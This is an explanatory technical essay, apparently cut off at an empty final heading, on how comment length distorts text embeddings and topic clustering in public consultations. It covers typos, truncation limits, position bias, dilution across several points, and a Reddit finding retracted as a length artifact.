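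In most encoders, attention mixes the comment's words into a marker's vector, so the assumption that this vector never changes is too strong. It is closer to true in decoder language models, the type behind most chatbots, where each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the first token in such a model draws only on itself, so the attention step treats it the same way whatever follows. Full stops and line breaks can end up in a similar state. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such tokens have activations hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens.

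If an average included a token of that size, the token would make up almost all of it. But these extreme values occur in the model's middle layers, while an embedding usually comes from the last layer. Many encoders built from decoder models also don't average. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that these encoders typically use either the last token's vector or an average. The two papers on extreme activations make the marker explanation plausible, but neither tests it on short comments.

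### Can an encoder register brevity itself?

Short comments could also end up together because the encoder represents their shortness, as in the learned preference for equal lengths. *In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) offers quite direct evidence of this. The researchers asked 1,004 Americans to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation. They requested at least two or three sentences for each, because their pilot questions had produced brief answers, often of one word. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses each embedding as a combination of a few recurring patterns. A language model described what the answers in which each pattern was strongest had in common.

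One of the patterns in the answers about race was described as "uses single-word or very short descriptions of race/ethnicity". Wang and colleagues discarded it as a minor detail of writing, which made sense for a study of identity. It is useful for a study of length because the autoencoder worked only from the embeddings. Some of the pattern may be about content, because people who describe their race in one word mostly choose from a few common words.

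The embeddings of an encoder named SONAR reflect length much more directly. *SPARTA* (2025) reports the correlation between text length and each of SONAR's 768 embedding entries over 790 texts. One entry had a correlation of −0.956, so its value fell almost linearly as texts got longer. In a random sample of 100 entries, the average absolute correlation was 0.20. SONAR's embeddings can be turned back into text, which is probably easier when the length is known, so other encoders may have no such entry. In the small encoder examined in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, neither single entries nor the combinations of entries produced by PCA correlated strongly with length.

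Form can also outweigh subject matter in short texts. *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models* (Miller and Alexander, 2024) encoded 38,639 Twitter bios of up to 160 characters with BERTopic's default encoder, then assigned each to one of ten clusters. Several clusters had an obvious theme, such as right-leaning politics or family. The 39 human reviewers had difficulty naming three others, which the researchers called "Emojis", "Quotes" and "Twitter", and couldn't name a fourth, "General".

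The bios in the "Emojis" and "Quotes" clusters seem to have been grouped by how people wrote. This shows that short texts can cluster around something other than their writers' opinions, but not that brevity is the cause, because all of the bios were short. Miller and Alexander also had ChatGPT name the clusters, and its name for the emoji cluster described the content instead of what the bios had in common. An automatic label could therefore keep a council from noticing such a cluster.

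### The U-shape after centring

Centring, which subtracts the collection's average embedding from every embedding, is a standard way to remove the common direction, but it did not remove the effect of length when Liu and Shu tested it with DeBERTa. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, so the people and topics were the same at every length. Before centring, similarity rose steadily with length. After centring, it was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

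The toy model gives a first idea of why. After scaling to unit length, a 4-token comment has a component of 0.52 along the common direction, and a 100-token comment has 0.86. If the collection contains equal numbers of each, the average is 0.69. Subtracting it leaves every short comment with −0.17 in that direction and every long one with +0.17. Two comments of the same length now have a positive product in this direction, which raises their similarity. Comments of middling length are left with about zero, so this direction adds almost nothing to their similarity.

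Subtracting the same vector from every embedding changes the angles between comments but not the distances, because it moves the point from which the angles are measured. From the middle of the collection, the short comments lie on one side and the long ones on the other.

The toy model reproduces the pattern but not its size. After centring, its similarity is only 0.04 between two short comments and 0.10 between two long ones. The mismatch is worse for DeBERTa, as a rough calculation shows. With unit vectors, the average similarity within a large group is the squared magnitude of the group's average vector. Before centring, the average similarity was 0.904 for the ten-word versions and 0.924 for the whole collection, so the two average vectors have magnitudes of about 0.951 and 0.961. If they pointed in the same direction, they would be only 0.01 apart, and the similarity after centring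 would be around 0.001. To get 0.337, they must be about 0.22 apart, with nearly all of that distance at right angles to the common direction.

The ten-word versions must therefore share some feature of their own, in addition to having less of what all comments share. Liu and Shu similarly describe very short and very long comments as each occupying a region away from the average. They also found that length still showed in several of the collection's main directions after centring.

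It is unclear what the short versions share. Start and end markers could make them look alike, since they make up 2 of about 12 tokens in a ten-word text and 2 of about 152 in a 150-word text. The design of the test may also contribute, because the ten-word versions were the openings of long comments, cut off mid-thought, and many people open in similar ways ("I think that", "As a conservative"). A complete comment of about ten words, such as "Keep the cars, my customers can't carry paint on the bus", might not end up in the same region.

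### One typing error in a three-word answer

Typing errors scatter short comments. In the childcare answers, Jiang and colleagues found 1,163 errors that they thought likely to affect the results, such as "Uncertanty" for "Uncertainty". They considered these errors most serious in very short answers, where each word matters a lot.

Typos start to do damage when the software splits the text into tokens. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary and breaks any word outside it into smaller pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. Some errors do less harm because the useful pieces survive, as when "robustnessd" becomes "robust", "ness" and "d" (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022, *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders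 for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*). According to *TokSuite* (2025), errors tend to affect tokenizers more if they keep whole words as single tokens, because one wrong character can turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination of pieces.

If a misspelling breaks "stay" in "Cars should stay" into two meaningless pieces, half of the comment's four tokens are wrong. The same error in the shopkeeper's 200 words affects about 1% of the tokens. Giving one token fresh noise represents such an error in the toy model. A 100-token comment then has a similarity of 0.999 with its correctly spelled version, compared with 0.76 for a three-token comment and 0.11 for a one-token comment. At 0.11, "Uncertanty" would be almost as far from "Uncertainty" as from any other word.

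Experiments with real models also find that single errors matter, though none of them used survey answers. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) tested a small language model on 110 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair had a wrong or swapped character in one important word. The model's final states for the two prompts had an average similarity of 0.857. It is hard to say whether that is a large shift without knowing how similar the same model's final states are for unrelated prompts.

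Li and colleagues ran a more practical test with web searches, misspelling one keyword in each. The searches averaged six words, about the length of a short survey answer. The quality of the top ten results fell by about 42% with Contriever, an older encoder, and 17% with BGE-M3, a member of the BGE family. It fell by 6 to 12% with three newer encoders built from large language models. On another set of searches, which averaged 9.2 words, quality fell by about 24% with Contriever. Length may explain part of that difference, because one misspelled word is a smaller share of a longer search, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

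It also matters which word contains the error. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas gave each word a one-in-five chance of a typing error, again in web searches of about six words. With correct spelling, a relevant passage appeared among the top 50 results for 73% of the searches. This fell to 46% when the errors could affect any word, and to 34% when they affected only phrases that also occurred in the relevant passage, which were mostly names. In a one-word answer, any error usually falls on the keyword, whereas long comments also contain plenty of words like "the" and "was", in which an error does little harm.

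Finding one passage among millions is harder than sorting answers into thirty topics, and spelling errors had little effect on the topics in the childcare data. When Jiang and colleagues compared BERTopic's results before and after correcting the spelling, 27 of the 30 topics shared at least four of their five top words with a topic from the other version, and average coherence was 0.09 both times. But more of the answers were assigned to a topic after the correction. Spelling errors seem to affect whether a particular person's answer is counted in a topic more than which topics BERTopic finds.

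### A tight heap or the outlier bin

Density-based clustering sharpens the contrast between repeated and unusual short answers. If forty residents answer the question about Station Street with "No", their embeddings are identical, so the 15 nearest neighbours UMAP finds for each answer are all other copies of "No". The forty answers therefore form an extremely dense group with hardly any links to the rest of the map. HDBSCAN makes this group a cluster if the minimum cluster size is 10. With a minimum of 50, the forty answers would be too few to form a cluster of their own.

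A short answer in unusual words lies in a sparse area, far from its nearest neighbours, so HDBSCAN is likely to label it an outlier. If the analyst uses k-means instead, as in *A comparative analysis of topic modelling techniques*, the algorithm assigns the comment to a cluster that it barely resembles, and the analyst cannot tell this from the resulting clusters.

In the childcare survey, BERTopic assigned between 59.4% and 72.7% of the answers to a topic, depending on the encoder and on how Jiang and colleagues prepared the text. It left out between about 3,900 and 5,800 answers. The retention rates aren't broken down by length, so we can't tell how many of these were among the roughly 4,900 answers of five words or fewer. Longer texts can also end up as outliers if they cover several subjects. *Personally meaningful life events from adolescence to young adulthood* reports that BERTopic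 left out 20.1% of the text segments in a study of young people's lives.

Some indirect evidence suggests that short answers made up a good part of the loss in the childcare survey. The version that kept the most answers combined the larger OpenAI encoder with the added question, and adding the question lengthens very short answers the most in proportion. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because in the versions without it, the researchers also removed punctuation and very common words before embedding, which made short answers even shorter. Lists of common words often include "no" and "not", in which case "not enough money" would become "enough money".

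The standard tests of topic-modeling tools provide little evidence about very short comments. Jiang and colleagues point out that the original evaluation of BERTopic excluded documents with fewer than five words.

Very short comments can both collapse and scatter within one consultation. They collapse when many people use the same words, and perhaps also when the software averages in the markers or the encoder's output reflects how short the comments are. They scatter when people choose different words for the same view or misspell the only word that carries it. If another forty residents of Station Street oppose the ban, each in their own three words, such as "Cars should stay", "Keep our parking" or "Traders need custmers", the council may see one tight cluster of forty and forty outliers, although all eighty people gave the same answer.

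## What happens to very long comments?

Almost every word of a three-word answer affects its embedding, but a view stated in one sentence of a comment several hundred words long may have little or no effect. The software may cut that sentence off, the encoder may give it less weight because it comes late, or the comment's other points may dilute its effect.

### How the end of a comment gets lost

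By default, BERTopic runs its encoder through the open-source library Sentence Transformers. Each encoder has a max_seq_length setting, which is the maximum number of tokens the library keeps from the start of a comment. The encoder turns these tokens into an embedding of the usual size, so nothing in the output shows that text is missing.

BERTopic's default encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a limit of 256 tokens, or about 150 to 200 English words. This estimate is based on the Sentence Transformers documentation page *Computing Embeddings*, which gives 512 tokens as about 300 to 400 words.

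One user complained that the library truncates texts without displaying a message, and asked for the limit to be raised from 256 to 512 tokens. Replying for the library's developers in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, Aarsen said the limit of 256 was deliberate because it roughly matched the length of the training texts. Aarsen had tried several limits on a search benchmark about COVID-19, scored from 0 to 1. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 lowered the score from 0.472 to 0.461. Much shorter limits improved the score, up to 0.597 at 32 tokens, until it fell to 0.252 at 8 tokens.

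This is a good reason not to expect much from a higher limit with this encoder. The ends of comments may still matter, though, because a letter to the council may only thank the council in its first lines, while a scientific text usually starts by giving its subject, which is what a search needs.

The limit can also depend on how an analyst loads the encoder, because the tokenizer has its own length setting. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001 found that the tokenizer of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, loaded separately, allowed up to 512 tokens. Another encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, has settings of 384 and 512. In *max model size / max seq length*, paulmoonraker asked which one applies, and Aarsen answered that the library uses 384. Two analysts could therefore embed the same long comment with the same encoder and get different results.

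### Which encoders still truncate comments?

The limits of encoders in use today differ by a factor of more than a hundred. At the low end are small sentence encoders such as all-mpnet-base-v2, which Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* recommends for sentences and short paragraphs. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* gives a limit of 8,192 tokens, and Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) gives one of about 32,000. For BERT and its successor ModernBERT, on which developers have built many encoders, the figures come from Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*

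A new version of an encoder can have a lower input limit than the one before it. An earlier Gemini encoder's limit fell from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 when it left its experimental stage, as a reply to Huddleston confirmed in *Is gemini-embedding-001 the GA version of gemini-embedding-exp-03-07?* on Google's developer forum.

| Encoder or base model | Limit in tokens | Rough equivalent in English words | Source |
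|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 256 | 150–200 | Sentence Transformers |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 384 | 225–300 | Hugging Face |
| BERT-base | 512 | 300–400 | Yu and colleagues |
| gemini-embedding-001 | about 2,000 | 1,200–1,600 | Huddleston |
| ModernBERT | about 8,000 | 4,700–6,300 | Yu and colleagues |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 8,192 | 4,800–6,400 | Google |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | about 32,000 | 19,000–25,000 | Jina AI |

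The word counts apply the library's rule of thumb to every row, although newer tokenizers split words somewhat differently.

A limit of 8,000 tokens avoids truncating nearly anything a resident would type into a form, though an organisation's twenty-page submission could still exceed it. But small encoders are still in use. Superlinked's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a vendor's page updated in August 2026, describes the model as the most downloaded embedding model on Hugging Face, with well over 200 million downloads a month. Automated systems probably account for many of these downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to how many consultations use the model.

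How much truncation matters also depends on the consultation. Answers in the childcare survey were so short that even a limit of 256 tokens would affect very few people. Planning consultations that invite letters are more likely to be affected.

A high limit doesn't guarantee that an encoder handles long texts well, either. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten encoders on searches in ten languages. NV-Embed-v2 scored 70.5 out of 100 when the text to find had up to 512 tokens, but only 16.3 when it had about 1,500 to 2,000. The researchers note that the model's developers trained it mainly on short texts, and mostly in English.

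### An objection in the last forty words

Suppose a retired bus driver sends the council 400 words about Station Street. The driver uses the first 50 to thank the council for asking and introduce themselves, and the next 310 to describe how the street has changed, last year's roadworks and the bus timetable. In the last 40, the driver says that the ban is a mistake and the council should drop it.

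At 1.5 tokens per word, the comment has about 600 tokens. An encoder with a 256-token limit processes roughly the first 170 words, a 384-token encoder the first 255, and a 512-token encoder the first 340. The objection starts at word 361, so it is cut off in all three. If the driver uses plainer words that average 1.3 tokens each, the 512-token encoder keeps most of the objection, but all of it is still lost in the other two.

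Truncation also increases the share of the text taken up by the thanks and introduction, from an eighth of the full comment to nearly a third of what all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeds. If many people open their letters in the same polite way, this could make their embeddings more alike. And if a neighbour had sent the same text with a last paragraph in favour of the ban, the two embeddings would be identical, because truncation removes that paragraph.

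Even the 200-word comments from the shopkeeper and the parent could lose their conclusions. At the same rate, each comment has about 300 tokens, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would drop roughly the last 30 words, in which one writer opposes the ban and the other supports it.

### Does late text count for less?

An encoder with a higher length limit would process the bus driver's objection, but the objection might still affect the embedding less than it would have at the start of the comment, which researchers call position bias.

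In an early study, *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) took 200 texts from each of five collections, including Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and inserted meaningless placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end. They then compared the embedding of each altered text with that of the original. Insertions at the beginning reduced the similarity by up to 12.3% more than insertions at the end. In one comparison, the average similarity for the most sensitive group of encoders was 0.819 after an insertion at the beginning and 0.968 after one at the end, while the figures for the least sensitive group were 0.981 and 0.999. Similarly, deleting half of a text's sentences from the beginning gave a median similarity 10.6% lower than deleting them from the end.

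Truncation may have exaggerated these gaps. Lee and colleagues cut texts that exceeded an encoder's limit, so placeholder text at the end of an overlong document would have been cut and had no effect.

In another test, the researchers estimated how much each sentence contributed to the embedding of the whole text. Earlier sentences had larger weights even when the sentences were shuffled, so writers' habit of putting important things first can't be the only reason. However, the correlation between position and weight was only −0.13 in the group of encoders where it was strongest, so position explained less than 2% of the variation in the weights.

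To separate the effect of position from that of length, Zeng and colleagues used questions whose answer was in a known part of a text, grouped the texts by length, and compared search quality across 20 answer positions within each group. In texts of up to 512 tokens, quality was on average 18% lower at the worst position than at the best. In texts of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, the gap was 41%. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of 20 positions, so the figure for short texts probably overstates the bias. Most of the encoders did worse when the answer came late.

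The gap can be smaller in commercial encoders. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on passages of 500 to 1,024 words. The model scored 86.1 when the relevant information came early, 83.8 when it was in the middle and 82.1 when it came late. For a 400-word comment, position bias is probably a much smaller problem than truncation, which removes the objection altogether.

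### Encoders that use the last token

Encoders built from decoder language models might be expected to have the opposite bias. In such a model, only the last token can draw on the whole text. As *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) explains, developers therefore add a marker to the end of the text and use its vector as the embedding. According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), earlier studies found that this vector depends heavily on the tokens near the end. That would help the bus driver, whose objection comes last.

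But the Qwen3 encoders that Zeng and colleagues tested did better with information at the start, even though they take the embedding from the last token. NV-Embed-v2, which averages its token vectors after an extra attention step, did better with information at the end.

Yu and colleagues' experiments help explain this. They trained four versions of each of eight language models as search encoders. The answers to the training questions were always at the beginning of the text for one version, always in the middle for another, always at the end for a third, and evenly spread for the fourth. Before this training, the decoder models favoured the end of a text. Afterwards, all eight models did best where the answers had been during training.

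A small Qwen3 model trained on early answers scored 0.672 on answers near the start of a passage and 0.407 on those furthest from it. When trained on late answers, it scored 0.415 and 0.702, respectively. Training on answers spread evenly across positions reduced the gap between the best and worst positions by 56 to 87%, compared with the most biased version of each model. Yu and colleagues also trained one model with four pooling methods, and the bias matched the training data each time. Common training collections put the relevant passage early, which may explain why so many encoders give little weight to late text.

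These results mostly come from search tasks, and making a cluster map involves no search. But Yu and colleagues also compared the embedding of a whole document with the embeddings of its ten parts. After the Qwen3 model was trained on examples with answers early in the document, its document embedding was closer to the first part. After training on examples with late answers, the pattern reversed. The bias is therefore in the embedding itself, which clustering also uses.

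Encoders that use the last token may have a separate problem with length. *Causal2Vec* warns that they can skew the meaning of long texts. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the quality of last-token embeddings falls sharply as texts get longer, and that averaging across tokens is more robust.

### When a comment changes the subject

Position matters more when a text covers separate subjects. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document in every possible order and embedded each version. They measured how similar each version was to each article on its own. Because every article took every position, differences between positions couldn't come from the articles' content.

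With three English articles and the encoder jina-v3, which uses mean pooling, the embedding's average similarity was 0.79 to the first article, 0.51 to the second and 0.46 to the third. For mGTE, which uses a marker token at the start, the English similarities were more even, at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64. In German, mGTE's similarities were 0.94, 0.43 and 0.43, so the embedding mostly represented the first article. An analyst who has checked an encoder only on English comments could therefore miss a serious bias in a German consultation.

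Each article had 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, far more than a single point in a typical comment, so the effect may differ in size for comments. If it runs in the same direction, a comment that opens with a complaint about roadworks and then turns to the ban may be grouped with the complaints about roadworks.

### Four points in one comment

Even without position bias, a comment that makes several points can't be close to all of them. Gao and colleagues prove this for an embedding that is the plain average of its parts. Suppose a comment makes k points, each with an embedding of unit length, and distance is again one minus cosine similarity. Write C_pair for the average distance between two of the points, and C_mean for the average distance between the comment's embedding and each point. Their Theorem 1 is then

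C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) × C_pair)

Differing points partly cancel when averaged, leaving a vector with a squared magnitude of 1 − ((k − 1)/k) × C_pair. The average cosine similarity between this vector and the k points equals its magnitude, so their average cosine distance from it is 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) × C_pair).

If a comment makes two points that are 0.6 apart, its embedding is 1 − √0.7, or 0.16, from each of them. With four points that are 0.6 apart on average, the distance is 1 − √0.55, or 0.26. It rises to 0.32 with ten points and can't exceed 0.37 no matter how many the writer adds, so the first few points cause most of the dilution.

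A distance of 0.26 matters even though the points themselves are 0.6 apart, because the comment also moves closer to everything else. The table below shows the calculated effect for a large collection in which any two different points are 0.6 apart and each comment's embedding is the average of its points.

| Distance from the comment to | Comment with one point | Comment with four points |
|---|---|---|
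| a point it makes | 0 | 0.26 |
| a point it doesn't make | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| a comment with equally many points, none of them shared | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| the average of the whole collection | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Two four-point comments that share no points are 0.27 apart, almost as close as each is to the points it makes. Both are also much closer to the collection's average than a one-point comment is. On a cluster map, such comments would probably gather in the middle, between the groups of people who raised a single issue.

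Gao and colleagues also tested the relationship on a real encoder, the large version of BGE. They joined ten sentences from scientific abstracts into one text, using neighbouring sentences, sentences from further apart or random ones, and made 200 texts with each method. Then they embedded each text and, separately, each of its sentences. The more the sentences differed from each other, the further the text's embedding was from the sentences' embeddings, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This supports the direction of the effect but not the exact distances, since a rank correlation compares only the order.

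Lee and colleagues found that a weighted sum of sentence embeddings accounted for about 88% of the variation in the embedding of the full text, which suggests that averaging is a fair approximation. However, they chose the weights separately for each text to get the best fit.

In search tests, *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that encoders favoured shorter documents, whether or not those contained the answer. Dilution could help to explain this preference. When the researchers combined the length bias with others, such as a preference for early text, the encoders chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

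### One comment, one cluster

Dilution and position bias can put the same comment in different places on the map. If the encoder weights all four points about equally, the comment ends up in the middle, but if the first point dominates, it ends up among comments that make only that point.

What happens to the comments in the middle then depends on the clustering method. HDBSCAN would probably label a few scattered ones as outliers, but a large number could form a dense, general cluster whose members have little in common except that they raised many issues. With k-means, when four centres are almost equally near a comment, a slight difference in wording can determine which cluster it joins. These are predictions from the geometry, because the experiments above measured distances and search results, not the cluster membership of real comments.

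The last problem is that most tools assign each comment to only one cluster, which even a perfect embedding wouldn't solve. Suppose 20 residents each write a line about the poor bus service, and another 40 write long comments about the bus service, deliveries, parking and roadworks, so 60 people have mentioned the bus service. The bus cluster contains only 20 people if the long comments form a general cluster, or 30 if k-means spreads them evenly over the four topics. A council that reads cluster sizes as levels of concern would underestimate concern about the bus service by at least half, unless the software had first split the comments into separate claims.

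The same thing happens to views. The shopkeeper's comment may go into a cluster about deliveries because it starts with that topic, and the report will then count the shopkeeper as worried about deliveries. The shopkeeper's opposition to the ban won't appear in any count.

BCause uses fuzzy clustering for arguments, which lets a comment belong to several clusters, but the degrees of membership are still calculated from the same diluted embedding. A comment that makes four points could get a membership of about a quarter in each of four clusters, and so could a vague comment that makes none of those points.

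## How large is the length effect in real collections of comments?

In August 2026, Fengming Liu posted a paper reporting that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressives had not. Three months later, Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew the finding because it was caused by the lengths of the comments. The search for the error produced the most detailed measurements so far of the length effect in real comments. These measurements cover how similar comments are on average but not which cluster each comment joins, and there is much less evidence about that.

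### A trend made of shrinking comments

Liu used 6.06 million comments posted between 2019 and 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Users there display their political leaning in a label, or flair, so Liu could sort the comments into left and right. For each group and month, Liu embedded a sample of 1,000 comments with DeBERTa and mean pooling, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. A higher average was supposed to mean that people in the group were writing more alike.

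Among right-flaired users in r/AskConservatives, the average score fell from 2019 to 2022 and then levelled off. Liu fitted a straight line to the months before December 2022 and extended it past ChatGPT's release. The later scores started 0.0081 above that line, which could suggest that ChatGPT interrupted a trend towards more varied writing. Left-flaired users in r/AskALiberal showed no such jump.

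Comment length had followed the same pattern. Right-flaired comments in r/AskConservatives averaged about 109 words in 2019 and 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. DeBERTa gives shorter comments lower similarity scores, so the shrinking looked like growing diversity. Once the comments stopped shrinking, the scores stopped falling, which looked like a jump next to a line that kept going down.

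The evidence for the original finding was weaker than it had seemed. The finding held up in several statistical designs, but they all started from the same similarity scores. A separate measure, based on the mix of words in each comment, also pointed to a narrowing on the right, but Liu later found that this measure had a 0.98 correlation with the spread of comment lengths. There had been a clear warning when Liu tried 2,377 different dates as the moment of change and the shift at ChatGPT's release ranked almost exactly in the middle.

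### The same comments, cut to different lengths

Liu and Shu's truncation test, which gave a U-shape after centring, also shows how much length alone can change a similarity score. They cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to each of five lengths between 10 and 150 words. Without centring, the results depended heavily on the encoder. For all-mpnet-base-v2, which had no steady trend, the table shows the range across the five lengths.

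| Encoder | Average similarity at 10 words | Average similarity at 150 words | Fall in average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 | 67% |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | 29% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.125–0.151 | 0.125–0.151 | 3% at most |

Similarity rose by 0.064 under DeBERTa, eight times the break in the original paper. BGE's rise was larger, at 0.16, but DeBERTa scores even unrelated comments at about 0.92, which leaves little room for an increase. The last column therefore gives distance, which is one minus similarity. Under DeBERTa, the longer versions were only a third as far apart as the ten-word ones. The toy model, which uses invented numbers, gives a 57% fall in distance between the same two lengths, which is between the DeBERTa and BGE results.

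Cutting a text to its first ten words removes most of what its author wrote, so the test measures the joint effect of fewer words and fewer points. Liu and Shu describe the content as fixed, but this is true only of the collection as a whole, which has the same authors and topics at every length. The test also provides little evidence about the shortest survey answers, many of which have fewer than ten words.

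### Keeping the lengths and throwing away the rest

The truncation test shows what effect length can have, but not how much of the Reddit trend it caused. To estimate that, Liu and Shu used a length-only placebo. They sampled up to 3,000 comments per group and month, 915,225 in all, and replaced each with a random comment of roughly the same length from any group and any month (a 120-word comment might replace a 100-word one). A month of short conservative comments thus became a month of similarly short comments from any group, on any topic. They then reran the whole analysis, and repeated the full procedure fifty times.

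For right-flaired users in r/AskConservatives, the placebo scores correlated with the real ones at 0.97. Both fell steeply in 2019 and 2020, reached their low point in 2022 and stayed flat afterwards. For left-flaired users in r/AskALiberal, the correlation was 0.82.

The original claim was based on an asymmetry, the right's break minus the left's. This was 0.0089 in the real sample and averaged 0.0072 in the placebos, so comments with no connection to the group or the month reproduced 81% of it. The placebo's asymmetry was statistically significant in 29 of the 50 runs. In a much cruder check, Liu and Shu added the average word count to the analysis of the real comments, and the asymmetry dropped from 0.0089 to 0.0024.

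The 81% is a share of one difference between two trends. It doesn't mean that length accounts for 81% of the similarity between two comments or determines 81% of cluster memberships. The percentage is also imprecise, because it depends on the size of the asymmetry. Judging by the asymmetry's p-value of 0.021, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.016.

A placebo also preserves other traits that normally vary with length. If short comments are mostly quick retorts and long ones are mostly policy arguments, the replacements will be too, so the measured effect of length will include the effect of that difference in content.

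### A simulation with one pool of comments

To deal with this problem, Liu and Shu built artificial groups from a single pool of 8,000 comments, each at least 200 words long. They embedded every comment at thirteen lengths from 3 to 200 words. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from the pool and cut them to match the lengths of the real comments. The artificial groups therefore had the same mix of people, politics and topics, and differed only in where their comments were cut off.

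Under DeBERTa, the simulation produced an asymmetry of 0.0069, which is 78% of the real one and close to the placebo's 81%. The placebo uses complete comments whose content may vary with length, while the simulation controls the content but uses comments that break off mid-thought. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is the best evidence that length itself, rather than something correlated with it, caused most of the apparent change.

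The simulation reproduced 96% of the asymmetry under BGE and all of it under all-mpnet-base-v2. Those percentages mean less because the asymmetry in the real comments was not statistically significant under either encoder.

Liu and Shu also ran a simpler version with two invented groups. Group A's comments became 30% shorter over the first two years and then stayed the same length, while the length of group B's never changed. Nothing happened to either group in December 2022, but the analysis reported a significant break at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa and 70% with BGE. The rate with all-mpnet-base-v2 was 10%, no more than the 10 to 15% that the statistical method produced when no lengths changed.

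Liu and Shu varied the size of the decline in comment length and found that, with DeBERTa, each further 10 percentage points of shortening added about 0.002 to the false break. The average length of the real right-flaired comments fell by 29%, from 94 words in 2019–20 to 67 in 2021–22. That decline alone would produce a false break of about 0.005.

### Longer answers gave the same false signal

Comments on Reddit had become shorter. Liu and Shu then looked at 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites, where some answers had become longer. Four of the sites are technical and four cover subjects such as history and travel. Researchers had already studied the effect of ChatGPT on Stack Exchange, because people can ask a chatbot a technical question instead of posting it.

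DeBERTa again gave longer texts higher similarity. When Liu and Shu cut 5,000 long answers to ten words, the average similarity was 0.902, compared with 0.955 at full length. The monthly scores also jumped after November 2022 on two technical sites:

| Site | Average answer, before and after | Jump in real answers | Jump in length-only placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 103 to 109 words | 1.62 | 1.90 |
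| Unix & Linux | 95 to 110 words | 1.63 | 2.09 |

The jumps are in standard deviations of each site's monthly scores in 2021 and 2022. The placebo jumped even more than the real answers did, and the rise in the real answers disappeared after Liu and Shu removed the part of the scores that was predictable from the placebo. Without the placebo, an analyst could easily have concluded that ChatGPT was making technical writing more uniform.

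The false signal on Reddit came from comments that stopped getting shorter, while on Stack Exchange it came from answers that got longer. But length didn't dominate on every site. The real scores correlated with the placebo at 0.96 and 0.81 on the two largest technical sites, while the median across all eight was 0.63.

An average over as many as 2,000 answers hardly moves from month to month, so even six extra words could cause a jump of 1.62 standard deviations on Super User. In the toy model, going from 103 to 109 words raises the similarity of two unrelated comments by only 0.003, which would not visibly change any cluster map. The length differences that matter for a map are larger, such as between a 5-word answer and a 150-word one, and a consultation can contain both.

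### Why the encoders differ

Average similarity is sensitive to anything that all the embeddings share. Suppose a group has n comments with embeddings of unit length, and s is the sum of those embeddings. The average similarity of all pairs is then

(s·s − n) / (n(n − 1))

The product s·s counts every pair twice and also each comment's similarity of 1 with itself, which is why the formula subtracts n. In a large group, the result is close to the squared magnitude of the group's average embedding, which we can call g. By Pythagoras, that squared magnitude splits into separate contributions from directions d₁, d₂ and so on, all at right angles to each other:

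average similarity ≈ (g·d₁)² + (g·d₂)² + (g·d₃)² + …

Liu and Shu used this to locate the length effect. A single direction accounted for 99.9% of the average similarity under DeBERTa, 99.4% under BGE and 94.4% under all-mpnet-base-v2. Under DeBERTa and BGE, this direction's contribution also rose and fell with comment length, with monthly correlations of 0.78 and 0.88 respectively.

Under all-mpnet-base-v2, length showed up mainly in the sixth to twentieth directions, with a correlation of 0.59. Those directions contribute very little to the average similarity, so the average stays nearly flat as texts get longer. But the embeddings may still contain information about length, and clustering methods use the distances between individual comments, which depend on all the directions. A flat line in the truncation test is therefore less reassuring about cluster maps than about average similarity.

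Training explains part of the difference. Unlike DeBERTa, the other two encoders were trained to compare sentences, which spreads unrelated texts further apart. Training can't be the whole explanation, because BGE had it and its similarities still rose steeply with length on Reddit. They hardly changed on Stack Exchange, so the size of the effect in one collection is a poor guide to its size in another, even for the same encoder. Liu and Shu didn't test BERTopic's default encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

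### Genuine differences can survive

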